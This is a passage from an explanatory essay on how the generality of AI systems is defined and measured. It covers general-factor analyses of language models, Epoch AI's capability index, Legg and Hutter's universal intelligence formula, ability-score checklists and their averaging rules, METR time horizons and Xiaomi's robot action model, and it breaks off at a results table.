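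The concrete examples are more useful. People have invented calculus and airliners, which natural selection can't have prepared them for, so human learning extends well beyond its evolved purpose. But people are poor at chess and at finding long routes, which are orderly problems that computers solve well. Human ability is therefore very broad but uneven, and neither man seems likely to deny this. They also weren't arguing about whether AGI had arrived. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos in January that Hassabis considered the systems of the time "nowhere near" human-level AGI.

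Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead. Such a system could learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new tasks. They expect it to come from specialisation, and doubt that one AI asked to both predict protein structures and fold laundry would match a specialist at either, unless it contained separate specialists. They argue that finite resources spread over infinitely many tasks leave nothing for each one, and that training on one task can worsen performance on another.

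The second argument has some support, such as Gato's weaker scores at Atari games. The first argument assumes that every task needs its own share of the resources. If tasks have a common structure, what a system learns for one also helps with others. A builder who wants a broad system also has a long but finite list of tasks in mind.

The proposal is also closer to AGI than its name suggests. A machine that could learn to surpass people at every human task would exceed what most definitions of AGI require, and Goldfeder and colleagues say that their definition is most similar to Chollet's. They object mainly to the word "general". They say this is not a quibble, because the field uses the word to set its goal, and researchers who think people are general will try to imitate people. That worry is reasonable, but they define "useful" tasks as those that have utility without defining utility,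 so someone still has to decide which tasks count.

### The general factor across language models

Psychologists have a statistical meaning of "general intelligence" that doesn't depend on what a mind could do in principle. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single underlying ability, g, to account for it. To look for such a pattern, researchers use factor analysis. They make a table with a row for each test-taker and a column for each test, then try to reproduce the scores from fewer numbers than there are columns. With one factor, the model is

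score of i on test j = (loading of j) × (g of i) + remainder,

after adjusting every test to the same average and spread. The loading is how strongly a test reflects the factor. If the remainders are small, one number per test-taker predicts most of the results, and the tests are said to share a general factor.

According to Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), Burnell and colleagues first applied this to language models in 2023. Ilić and Gignac used many more models in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cover newer models.

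| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell's 2023 study | 29 | 27 | three factors: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | a general factor with 66 per cent of the variance |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | one factor with 75 per cent of the variance |
| Zhu | 96 model settings | 12 | one factor; the first component has 79 per cent of the variance |

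In people, the general factor typically accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variation in test scores. Ilić and Gignac suspect that the one they found in AI models was larger partly because their tests were so alike. They declined to call it artificial general intelligence because they would expect that to show up on spatial tests as well as verbal ones. The number of factors also depends on the statistical rule for deciding when to stop adding them. Zhu mentions another study, using 60 models and 44 benchmarks, that found eight factors. Still, such factors are useful in practice. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues showed in 2024 that a few of them could predict performance on other tasks, including ones where a model acts as an agent.

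The pattern exists partly because newer models are better at everything. When Zhu extracted three factors from the scores, release date accounted for about half the variation in the first factor, and removing the effect of date cut its share of the common variance from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. This doesn't make the factor an illusion, because the progress over time is real. But a shared trend could arise because one ability improved or because developers improved many abilities at once.

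Zhu also tried to predict scores on each benchmark from scores on the other eleven. Three factors did slightly better than one with linear methods, which predicted best, although only one had met the usual criteria for keeping a factor. One factor did better than three with methods based on decision trees. The scores may have some slight structure that a single factor doesn't capture.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index and its second dimension

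Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, turned the common pattern into a running score. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They place models and benchmarks on the same scale, so that

score of model m on benchmark b ≈ σ(a_b × (C_m − D_b)),

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, a_b is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Two models that never took the same test can be compared through others that overlap with both. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI set it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

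Epoch AI now builds the index from 41 benchmarks and assumes that a single dimension is enough, so the index can't be evidence that there is only one. The evidence comes from the scores themselves, where Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. The figure was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Epoch AI warns that comparing models from different years inflates these figures, since almost any test will rank a 2019 model below a 2025 one.

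Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analysed the same kind of data with principal component analysis, which is closely related to factor analysis, to find what a single score leaves out. The first component accounted for about half the variance, and every benchmark listed for it had a positive weight. The second was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at agent tasks, such as operating a computer, and relatively poor at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest scorers were all versions of Claude, Anthropic's series of models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

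Epoch AI contrasts two possible worlds. In a "deep" world, one ability lies behind all the benchmarks, and developers can only raise or lower everything together. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers work on each. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The second component of the benchmark scores slightly favors the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not also become exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI says this evidence is weak, and many of the scores were missing and had to be estimated from those of similar models.

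The general factor may also be getting weaker. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* finds that on four benchmarks, the first component explained 92 per cent of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64 per cent among those released from September 2024 onwards. Models trained to reason at length appeared in the later period. The first group has eight models and the second only four, so the fall could easily be due to chance.

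### Why a shared factor does not show generality

Suppose three systems take four tests, marked out of 100.

| System | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 40 | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| C | 60 | 90 | 30 | 0 |

Factor analysis first adjusts the scores on each test to have the same average and spread. The first test has an average of 40 and a standard deviation of 20, so its scores become −1, 0 and 1. The scores on the second test (average 60, standard deviation 30) and the third (average 20, standard deviation 10) become −1, 0 and 1 too. The three columns are now identical, so every correlation is 1 and a single factor accounts for all the variance. The fourth test has a standard deviation of zero, so the adjustment would divide zero by zero, and the analyst has to leave the test out. The result looks like perfect general intelligence, although even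 the best system fails one test completely and does poorly on another.

This could easily happen in practice. If somebody asked a hundred text-only chatbots to fold a shirt, they would all score zero, and the task would have no effect on the statistics. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* notes that a benchmark is also useless for factor analysis once all the leading models pass it, because their scores no longer vary. If every system could do everything perfectly, no scores would vary, so there would be no general factor.

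A factor therefore describes how a group of test-takers differ, and it can change with the group. In 2024 most people could solve ARC puzzles that the leading chatbots could not, while the chatbots beat most people at graduate-level science questions, so no single ranking would be correct for both tests. The factor also does not measure how general any one system is. Epoch AI cautions that a highly specialised model may score low on its index despite being very capable in its own domain, but a system that is mediocre at everything could get the same low score.

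In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021), José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed a measure that does apply to a single system. It requires tasks sorted by difficulty. A system's capability depends on how much it solves in total, and its generality depends on whether it solves everything up to some level of difficulty. For example, suppose there are eight tasks, two at each of four levels. One system solves all four tasks at the two easier levels and none of the harder ones. Another solves one task at every level. They are equally capable because both solve four tasks. But the first is general up to level two, while the second fails one of the two easiest tasks.

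This measure separates generality from capability better than a factor does, and a weak system can score well on it. But the score depends on how difficulty is defined. If difficulty means the share of people who fail a task, human abilities will look orderly almost by construction, and a chatbot's will look full of gaps. If it means the amount of computation required, the abilities of a person who recognises faces effortlessly but can't multiply two ten-digit numbers will look very uneven. More precisely, then, LeCun's complaint is that people may seem general partly because they have been measured against their own idea of what is easy.

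### Where jagged profiles come from

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, treats unevenness as the result of random gaps in what a system knows. Tasks are points on a line. The model knows the correct answers at scattered points and estimates everything in between from its nearest known point on either side. For a task at x in a gap from a to b, the expected squared error is

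(x − a)(b − x) / (b − a),

which is zero at both ends and largest in the middle. So two similar-looking questions can get very different answers if one is next to a known point and the other is halfway across a wide gap.

Gans compares this to a bridge whose supports are alternately 2 and 8 metres apart. The average span is 5 metres, but the long spans make up 80 per cent of the bridge, so a person crossing it is on a span that averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. In the same way, users run into a model's large gaps more often than a count of the gaps would suggest. Doubling the number of supports cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres, and the average a person experiences to 3.4. The crossing is safer, but 80 per cent of it is still on the long spans. Gans uses this to explain why larger models can make fewer errors overall and still fail in surprising places.

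The result depends on new knowledge landing at random or being spread evenly. If the builders put both extra supports for each 10-metre stretch into the 8-metre span, the longest span would be under 2.7 metres and the bridge would be much more even. Developers do something similar when they look for a model's failures and collect data to fix them, so scaling could reduce jaggedness if they know where the gaps are. Gans's model is theoretical, and Gans doesn't fit it to any particular AI system.

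Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, seem to find that models become more uneven as they improve. They asked 30 versions of 19 models for as many ideas as possible on each of 155 scientific questions. Stronger models gave very few ideas on some questions and a great many on others, while weak ones gave few on all of them. However, each run ended at the first idea that another model judged incoherent or too similar to earlier ones. Even if every question were equally hard for a model, chance alone would make the number of ideas vary more when runs are longer on average, so some of the extra spread probably comes from the scoring. Models also had different strengths in different sciences, but these comparisons rest on an average of about 17 questions per field.

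*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) examines what happens inside a network, using a game simple enough to check every answer. Each round, a small network sees four weights placed in five slots. Only the total in the first slot matters, and it counts as low, neutral or high. A high total turns a hidden switch on, a low total turns it off, and a neutral total leaves it unchanged. The switch sets the chances of a low, neutral or high total in the next round, which are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 when it is off, and 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 when it is on. Tsiokos trained networks only to predict these odds, then tested what they had learned about the totals.

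The networks had mostly learned the part they needed. A simple classifier could read the first slot's total from a network's internal state 97 to 98 per cent of the time, but the other four totals only 5 to 10 per cent. Predictions were almost perfect on average, but on some specially constructed sequences the predicted odds were wrong by about 0.25, the full difference between the two correct sets of odds, as if the network had the switch in the wrong position. The network misread boards mainly when the first slot's total was close to a boundary between low, neutral and high.

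Tsiokos then supplied the exact totals as an extra input, in effect giving the networks a perfect sensor for what they had learned unevenly. The networks misread at most 2 of the 24,435 possible boards when each possible total had its own input, but between 10 and 317 when the totals were written as numbers. Some wrong predictions remained even with exact totals, and Tsiokos can't fully explain them. In another test, a module that could already add perfectly began to make mistakes after a single step of further training on the prediction task, unless Tsiokos prevented that training from changing it. These are tiny networks, trained from three random starting points on one artificial game, and Tsiokos leaves open whether large models behave the same way.

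## How depth and breadth are measured and combined into a score

Supporters of each of the four views can use the same AI system as evidence if they choose how to score it. When OpenAI's GPT-5 was released in August 2025, its average score over ten mental abilities was more than twice GPT-4's, which supports the view that narrow systems lack only breadth. Someone who thinks generality is a different kind of ability can point out that GPT-5 failed most of Chollet's puzzles. A follower of Brooks can object that none of the ten abilities involves touch or movement, and someone who agrees with LeCun can add that a list of human abilities only measures how closely a system resembles a person.

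To test how much the definition of AGI matters, Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, applied several definitions to the claim that current chatbots are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed under definitions based on task performance but failed under those based on levels of capability, on human mental tests and on efficiency of learning. Economic definitions gave no verdict without evidence about how much labour the systems replace, and a sixth position rejects yes-or-no verdicts. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, from sources published in 2024 and 2025, so another reader might place some of them differently. It is still hard to dispute the paper's main point that these definitions measure different quantities.

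Anyone who wants a single score has to choose a list of tasks, a measure of depth for each task, and a rule for combining the results. Any of these choices can change which of two systems is rated more general.

### A sum over every possible environment

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter included everything instead of choosing a list. Their *Universal Intelligence* (2007) says that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their example, if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

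An environment is anything that exchanges signals with the agent and gives it rewards. One of their examples is a game in which the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins land heads, and wins the coins if it is right. With fair coins, the agent does best by always guessing one. If the coins are heavily biased, it has to notice this and change its guess, so its total reward depends partly on how fast it learns.

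The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is never more than 1, and it serves as the measure of depth. Breadth comes in through the sum. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so each extra bit halves an environment's weight.

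The weights can give a narrow agent a higher score than a broader one. Suppose there were only three environments, whose shortest programs are 2, 4 and 10 bits long, so their weights are 1/4, 1/16 and 1/1,024. An agent that gets the full reward in the first and nothing in the others scores 0.25. An agent that gets 0.7 in the first and the full reward in the other two scores 0.175 + 0.0625 + 0.001, or about 0.24.

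*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that an agent's score under the full formula depends almost entirely on environments that need programs of 100 bits or fewer, although almost all environments need longer ones. Legg and Hutter chose the weights to favour agents that prefer simple explanations. But 100 bits is only about a dozen characters of text, so an environment as complicated as a kitchen would normally count for almost nothing.

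An environment's weight also depends on the programming language, because the same environment may need a longer program in one language than in another. A kitchen, for example, would count for more in a language that had kitchens built in. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, explain that a language designed for handling lists would give more weight to environments that lists describe compactly, while one designed for logic would favour environments with logical rules. Changing the language changes K, the length of the shortest program, by no more than a fixed number of bits, but a difference of only 20 bits multiplies or divides a weight by about a million.

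Nobody can compute the score exactly, whatever language is used. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) traces this to the halting problem. Proving that a program is the shortest one that does a job requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those run for a very long time, and no general procedure can determine whether a program will eventually stop. The score is also a sum over infinitely many environments.

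Legg and Veness therefore estimated the score by sampling. They generated random programs in a tiny language with eight basic commands, ran each program as an environment, and averaged the rewards that an agent received. Every extra bit halves the chance of generating a particular program, so short programs turn up more often and the average needs no separate weighting. They discarded programs that took more than 1,000 steps to respond. The first bit of each program determined whether to reverse the rewards, so an agent that acted at random would average zero. The test is usable, but it measures skill at small abstract puzzles.

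The formula can't show whether extra sensors would make a system more general, because it assumes that the agent can already exchange signals with every environment. Testers would have to turn a camera's readings into text before they could test a text-only chatbot on them. The formula also gives an agent the same credit for built-in knowledge as for fast learning, which Chollet's definition was meant to prevent.

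### Ten human abilities, ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory in psychology, which grew out of about a century of factor analysis of mental tests. The theory has three layers: a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as memory and reasoning in the middle, and dozens of narrow skills at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten of the broad abilities and gave each a tenth of the total score. A system scores 100 per cent if it matches a well-educated adult on all ten. The table shows the percentage each model achieved within each ability.

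| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 100 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | 20 | 40 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40 | 40 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 40 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | 30 | 30 |
| Average | 27 | 57 |

Many of the questions are easy for people. One is about Napoleon's strategy in his South African campaign, and tests whether the system realises there was no such campaign. The tests of memory storage check whether the system remembers something from an earlier conversation, such as the ending of a novel that the user shared the day before. GPT-5 got no points for memory storage or for avoiding made-up facts, and its score of 40 for retrieval came entirely from producing ideas and words quickly.

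Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks instead of supplying a fixed set of questions, so that testers can use the best material available at the time. They accept that different graders may give different scores. They also warn against crediting a system with an ability it lacks when it is using another ability to compensate. For example, a chatbot with a very large working memory can reread a whole project every time it answers, which looks like remembering the project. They say this uses a lot of computation and fails on work that takes days or weeks.

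New channels increased this score. Of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4, 12 came from tests with pictures or sound: four for vision, six for hearing and two for working memory. But the score for memory storage stayed at zero, so the new channels didn't give GPT-5 a lasting memory of what it saw and heard.

Whether a robot body would increase the score depends on which abilities are on the list. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), one standard version of the theory has 16 broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues left out six, including these five: smell, touch, the sense of one's own movements, skill of movement, and speed of movement. If these five were restored at equal weight and GPT-5 scored zero on all of them, its average would fall from 57 to 570/15, or 38. If engineers then gave it a body good enough to score 50 on each,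 the average would rise to about 55. The same body would add little or nothing to the score on the original list.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) and *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) give the body even more weight. Both start from the same psychological theory, score each domain as 0, 0.5 or 1, and divide the domains into two groups that each count for half the total score. The first paper justifies this division by the importance of the body in human thought. If sensing and moving make up one group, a chatbot with full marks in everything else scores only 0.5.

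Hendrycks and colleagues scored only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still relied on their figures in 2026. The table therefore no longer describes the leading models. Other tests suggest that newer models are still uneven. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 on professional tasks. They scored highest in computational mathematics and in agriculture and the environment (roughly 55 to 85 per cent), followed by business and law (about 50 to 55 per cent), but scored below 25 per cent in education. The two models had similar strengths and weaknesses. The paper suggests that this is partly because developers give models much more training in tool use for fields close to programming than for other professions.

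### Averages that hide a zero

Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system could score 90 per cent with no long-term memory storage, and recommend publishing all ten results alongside the total. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes calculating the total differently, because an ordinary average lets strength in one ability make up for the absence of another. Fourati thinks a general intelligence needs at least adequate performance in every essential ability.

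Fourati uses a family of averages called generalized means. For n scores s_1 to s_n,

M_p = [ (s_1^p + … + s_n^p) / n ]^(1/p).

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p approaches zero it becomes the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores, and with p = −1 it is the harmonic mean. The lower p is, the more the weakest scores matter. For example, a system that scores 50 and 50 has a mean of 50 for every p. A system that scores 80 and 20 also has an ordinary average of 50, but its geometric mean is 40 and its harmonic mean is 32.

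Fourati also imagines a successor to GPT-5 whose memory storage has risen from 0 to 30 while everything else has stayed the same. (Fourati gives GPT-5's ordinary average as 58, but the ten published scores average 57.)

| p | Type of average | GPT-5 | With memory storage at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ordinary | 57 | 60 |
| 0.5 | between ordinary and geometric | 49 | 57 |
| 0 | geometric | 15 | 54 |
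| −1 | harmonic | 0 | 49 |

The ordinary average rises by three points and the geometric mean by almost 40. The first result fits the view that memory is just one more item on the list, while the second roughly fits the view that a mind without lasting memory is crippled.

However, the size of the jump is largely an artefact of how zeros are handled. A single zero score would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces it with a tiny positive number. The table uses 0.0001 of a point, which makes the geometric mean about 15. With 0.000001 it would be about 10, and with one point about 39. No memory test could distinguish between these three scores, but going from the smallest to the largest nearly quadruples the geometric mean.

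To avoid choosing a single p, Fourati averages the results over every value from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-4 a score of 7 and GPT-5 a score of 24. Fourati considers the 24 more realistic than the ordinary average because it is closer to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a later set of Chollet's puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 10 and 18 per cent. This is weak support, because a percentage of puzzles solved and a blend of averages over ten abilities are on different scales and there is no reason to expect them to match. The 24 also depends on the value substituted for zero, and would be in the mid-30s if that value were one point.

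The idea behind the stricter averages is sound for some abilities, because reasoning depends on working memory and nobody can build on experience without remembering it. But an adult who was born blind and scored zero for vision and 100 for everything else would have an ordinary average of 90 and a geometric mean, calculated as in the table, of about 25. A rule that treats every ability as essential would rate this person as less general than Fourati's imagined successor to GPT-5. Anyone who argues for penalising zeros therefore has to specify which abilities a general intelligence can't do without, because the formula doesn't identify them.

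The choice of p can also reverse the order of two models. Fourati lists results on 17 benchmarks that Google DeepMind published for four models in late 2025. From these figures, GPT-5.1 has a slightly higher ordinary average than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58.2 to 56.5), but Claude has the higher geometric mean (42 to 40) and harmonic mean (17 to 11). Claude scored 36.2 per cent on a test of understanding computer screens, and GPT-5.1 scored 3.5. Yet this gap affects the harmonic mean less than Claude's lead of 1.6 to 1.0 per cent on a set of hard mathematics problems. A measure designed to detect serious weaknesses can therefore depend mostly on small differences between very low scores.

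### What counts as one task

Even with an ordinary average, the same answers can produce different scores depending on how the tasks are divided. If Hendrycks and colleagues had counted mathematics as two abilities, GPT-5 would have scored 100 on both, and its average would have been 670/11, or about 61. They test three kinds of memory storage: linking pieces of information, remembering the gist of stories and recalling things exactly. If they had counted these as three abilities, GPT-5 would have scored 0 on each, and its average would have been 570/12, or 47.5.

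The breadth formula B(p) has the same weakness. Suppose a list of 100 tasks includes chess, and its author splits that item into openings, middlegames and endgames. Stockfish can now do three of 102 tasks instead of one of 100, so its breadth score almost triples even though its abilities haven't changed.

Stricter averages are even more sensitive to this. Fourati takes the parts of each of the ten abilities and combines their scores by geometric mean. GPT-5's reasoning score drops from 70 to 19, largely because it failed a card-sorting test that makes up a tenth of the total. In this test, the system has to work out a hidden rule from being told whether each of its guesses is right. Its hearing score drops from 60 to almost nothing, because it got zero for rhythm, for judging music and for distinguishing the sounds within words. Fourati concludes that the original scores were inflated. But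 dividing abilities more finely also makes a zero more likely. If a psychologist divided human abilities finely enough, nearly everyone would get a zero for something, such as singing in tune or drawing a horse.

Some methods make the grouping and weighting of tests less arbitrary. Once somebody has chosen a programming language, program length determines Legg and Hutter's weights. Factor analysis can group tests on which scores rise and fall together, although the groups depend on who takes the tests. An employer could weight tasks by the hours people spend on them. These methods measure different things, so a system that looks broad to an employer may look narrow to a psychologist.

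### Whether all abilities should count equally

Reynolds (2025) objects in *From Checklists to Clusters* that equal weighting is itself a strong claim, because it assumes every ability matters as much as every other. It treats slowness and the inability to retain anything as equally serious failures, even though a slow system can still learn and reason if it has enough time, while one that retains nothing can't build on its experience.

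Reynolds would instead set the weight of ability i at

w_i = λ · g_i + (1 − λ) · s_i,

where g_i is how strongly the ability reflects the general factor in people, s_i is a judgment of how much other abilities depend on it, and λ is between 0.6 and 0.9. The values of g, and likewise those of s, add up to 1. As an illustration, Reynolds gives reasoning 14 per cent, knowledge and mathematics 13 each, working memory and reading and writing 12 each, vision and hearing 8 each, memory storage and retrieval 7 each, and speed 6.

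These weights raise GPT-5's score from 57 to about 64 on its published results, even though Reynolds objects that equal weights are too lenient on systems without lasting memory. They reduce the penalty for having no memory storage from ten points to seven, and give more credit for knowledge and mathematics, where GPT-5 is strong. The memory penalty probably shrinks because the general factor is derived from differences between people. Nearly everyone can form lasting memories, so human test scores are little help in judging what a mind would lose if it could form none. Reynolds acknowledges that human data are a provisional substitute for experiments on AI systems, and recommends publishing the equally weighted score too.

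The other part of the proposal measures how stable a system's abilities are over time. Suppose a model scores 70 per cent on reasoning today and 30 per cent on similar problems tomorrow. A single test today would record only the 70. Reynolds would repeat the tests after a delay, or without outside aids, and calculate the correlation r between a system's old and new results across the ten abilities. The stability of its profile is then (1 + r)/2. This measure can miss a decline, since a system whose scores all fell by half would keep the same pattern and get a perfect 1. Reynolds's second measure, the share of newly taught material that a system retains between sessions without help, is more relevant to generality.

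### Comparing systems with a sample of people

The protocol that Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026 would give each system a separate result for each of ten faculties, with no overall total. The faculties include memory, reasoning, attention, and executive functions such as planning and switching between ways of thinking. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the others.

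The protocol has three stages:

1. Give the system many tasks for each faculty, in varied formats and at varied levels of difficulty. The tasks should be private, so that nobody can train a system on the answers, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results.
2. Give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school and are otherwise representative of the population.
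3. For each faculty, calculate the percentage of these people that the system outperforms.

This prevents a high score for knowledge from hiding a zero for learning. Keeping the tasks private partly addresses Chollet's objection that developers can raise a system's skill at a task with enough training data or built-in knowledge, although they could still train it on similar tasks. Because learning is one of the ten abilities scored, a system with many fixed skills can't get a good profile unless it can also learn.

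Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the human median in all ten faculties would probably do well in many real-world settings, while one below the median in any faculty has a significant weakness and would probably struggle in some settings. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. The proportion would be larger because people who are good at one faculty tend to be good at others, but most adults would still fall below the median in at least one. A system that does so is therefore not necessarily less general than people are.

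The counting problem also arises within each faculty, because evaluators still have to combine the results of the tasks for memory, or for perception, into one result. Burnell and colleagues do not specify how. They would also test separately how well a system integrates information from each combination of senses. Three senses give four combinations of two or more, and four senses give 11, so each new sense adds many tests beyond its own.

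So far this is a plan for measuring systems. The paper's three profiles describe hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues report large gaps in the available tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. People who think generality is a different kind of ability most want to measure learning and metacognition.

### Depth measured by the length of a task

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures depth in units of time. Its researchers record how long skilled people take to do each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then have a model attempt the same tasks. They fit a curve to the results, which can be written as

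P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t / h)^b],

where t is the time a skilled person needs and b is how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time, so h is its 50 per cent time horizon. It measures how long the task would take a person, not how long the model works.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR estimated a horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the leading models. At a required success rate of 80 per cent, the horizon fell to 15 minutes. If the same curve held at 99 per cent, the horizon would be under 40 seconds, although METR's tasks can't measure such high reliability.

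The gap can be much larger. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, in late 2025, were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent and 27 minutes at 80 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a shorter horizon at 50 per cent, 2 hours 42 minutes, but a slightly longer one at 80 per cent, 32 minutes. These estimates have wide margins of error, so the difference at 80 per cent may not be real, but Opus 4.5's lead of about two hours at 50 per cent had disappeared. Someone who can check the work and try again may care more about the 50 per cent figure, but anyone who can't needs the 80 per cent one.

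Horizons also depend on the kind of work. METR compared several fields in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025), using less detailed data than in its main study. On software, mathematics contests and science questions, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more. On tasks that required operating a computer by looking at the screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, a few minutes at most. Horizons were growing at similar rates in both groups. The horizon for Tesla's driving software was growing more slowly, doubling about 0.6 times a year.

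The software horizons have since become much longer. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks don't reliably measure longer horizons.

Time horizons can be used to count the fields in which a system can do tasks that take a person, say, an hour. But the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine, because some things that are easy for people are hard for machines (Moravec's paradox). Picking a sock up off the floor takes a person about two seconds, and a system with a 16-hour horizon in software may have no way of doing it.

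## Whether more robot data produces robots that can do most tasks

Supporters of the breadth view expect robots trained on more data to learn skills such as picking up socks. They predict that the range of things a robot can do will grow steadily as developers record more tasks, rooms and objects, even in homes and jobs missing from the recordings. According to The Robot Report, Elon Musk of Tesla and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia believe that within a few years this approach will give us humanoid robots that can perform surgery, replace factory workers or serve as butlers.

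Critics expect more data to improve robots mainly in conditions similar to those the data covers. Nie, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Teach and Grow*, argue that a robot trained this way is reliable only in physical conditions that its makers have covered, so each unfamiliar object, sensor or body requires more data and retraining. These conditions multiply, so ten positions for a bowl, ten camera angles, ten degrees of clutter and ten materials make 10,000 combinations. Nie and colleagues have a stake in this argument because they propose an alternative, in which the general model GPT-6 Astra directs the robot without retraining, but other roboticists share the worry.

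Both sides expect more data to help with tasks that resemble the data. They disagree about how fast robots will improve and how much they will improve at other tasks, so the most useful experiments use rooms, tasks and robot bodies that were not in the training data.

### From camera images to a chunk of motions

Early attempts to put large AI models into robots used them only to recognise objects and interpret requests, and left movement to software written by engineers, as Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues recount in *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026). Most large projects now train a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot motions. Developers usually start with a model that has learned from the web how pictures relate to text, then train it on recordings that pair camera images with the movements of a robot or person.

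Guo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, describe a model of this kind from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi. It works roughly like this:

1. The vision-language part processes the current camera images and an instruction, such as a request to put some shoes on a rack.
2. A smaller network receives the result, along with the robot's own state, such as the position of its arms.
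3. This network starts with a block of random numbers, which stand for all the motions over the next short stretch of time. Roboticists call the block an action chunk.
4. The network estimates how the whole chunk should change to become a sensible movement, and moves the numbers a fifth of the way. It does this five times.
5. The robot carries out the chunk, or the first part of it, then takes new pictures and starts again.

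The update in the fourth step is

a(τ + 0.2) = a(τ) + 0.2 × v,

where a is the chunk, τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished movement), and v is the network's estimate of the change needed. Suppose the right movement is 3 centimetres to the left and the random starting number means 2 centimetres to the right, or −2. The correct v is 5, so each of the five updates adds 1 and the chunk ends at 3. To teach the network to estimate v, the developers mix recorded movements with random noise and train it to predict the way back.

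The network starts from random noise because people do the same task in different ways. If half the demonstrators reach around a cup on the left and half on the right, a network that learned the average would drive the arm into the cup. With random starting points, the network can produce either route.

### Xiaomi's 100,000 hours of recordings

Robot recordings are expensive because a person usually has to steer the robot by remote control. Guo and colleagues got most of their data without robots. People carried handheld grippers and wore cameras while doing tasks in homes, shops, offices, factories and outdoor spaces, which produced over 100,000 hours of recordings. Software cut these into segments of equal length, and an AI model took about two weeks to caption each segment with a description of how the scene had changed.

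Xiaomi's model first learned to produce the motion that would cause each captioned change. It then learned to control a robot and follow ordinary instructions from about 10,000 more hours of data, including 7,200 from Xiaomi's own robots.

To see what the handheld recordings contributed, Guo and colleagues trained versions of the model on an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of about 20,000 hours, the most their computing budget allowed. They tested robots on putting away shoes, packing a bag, organising a table and tidying a sofa. The training data included these tasks, but not the rooms or the particular objects used in the tests.

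| Parameters | Hours of handheld recordings | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 0 | 26 |
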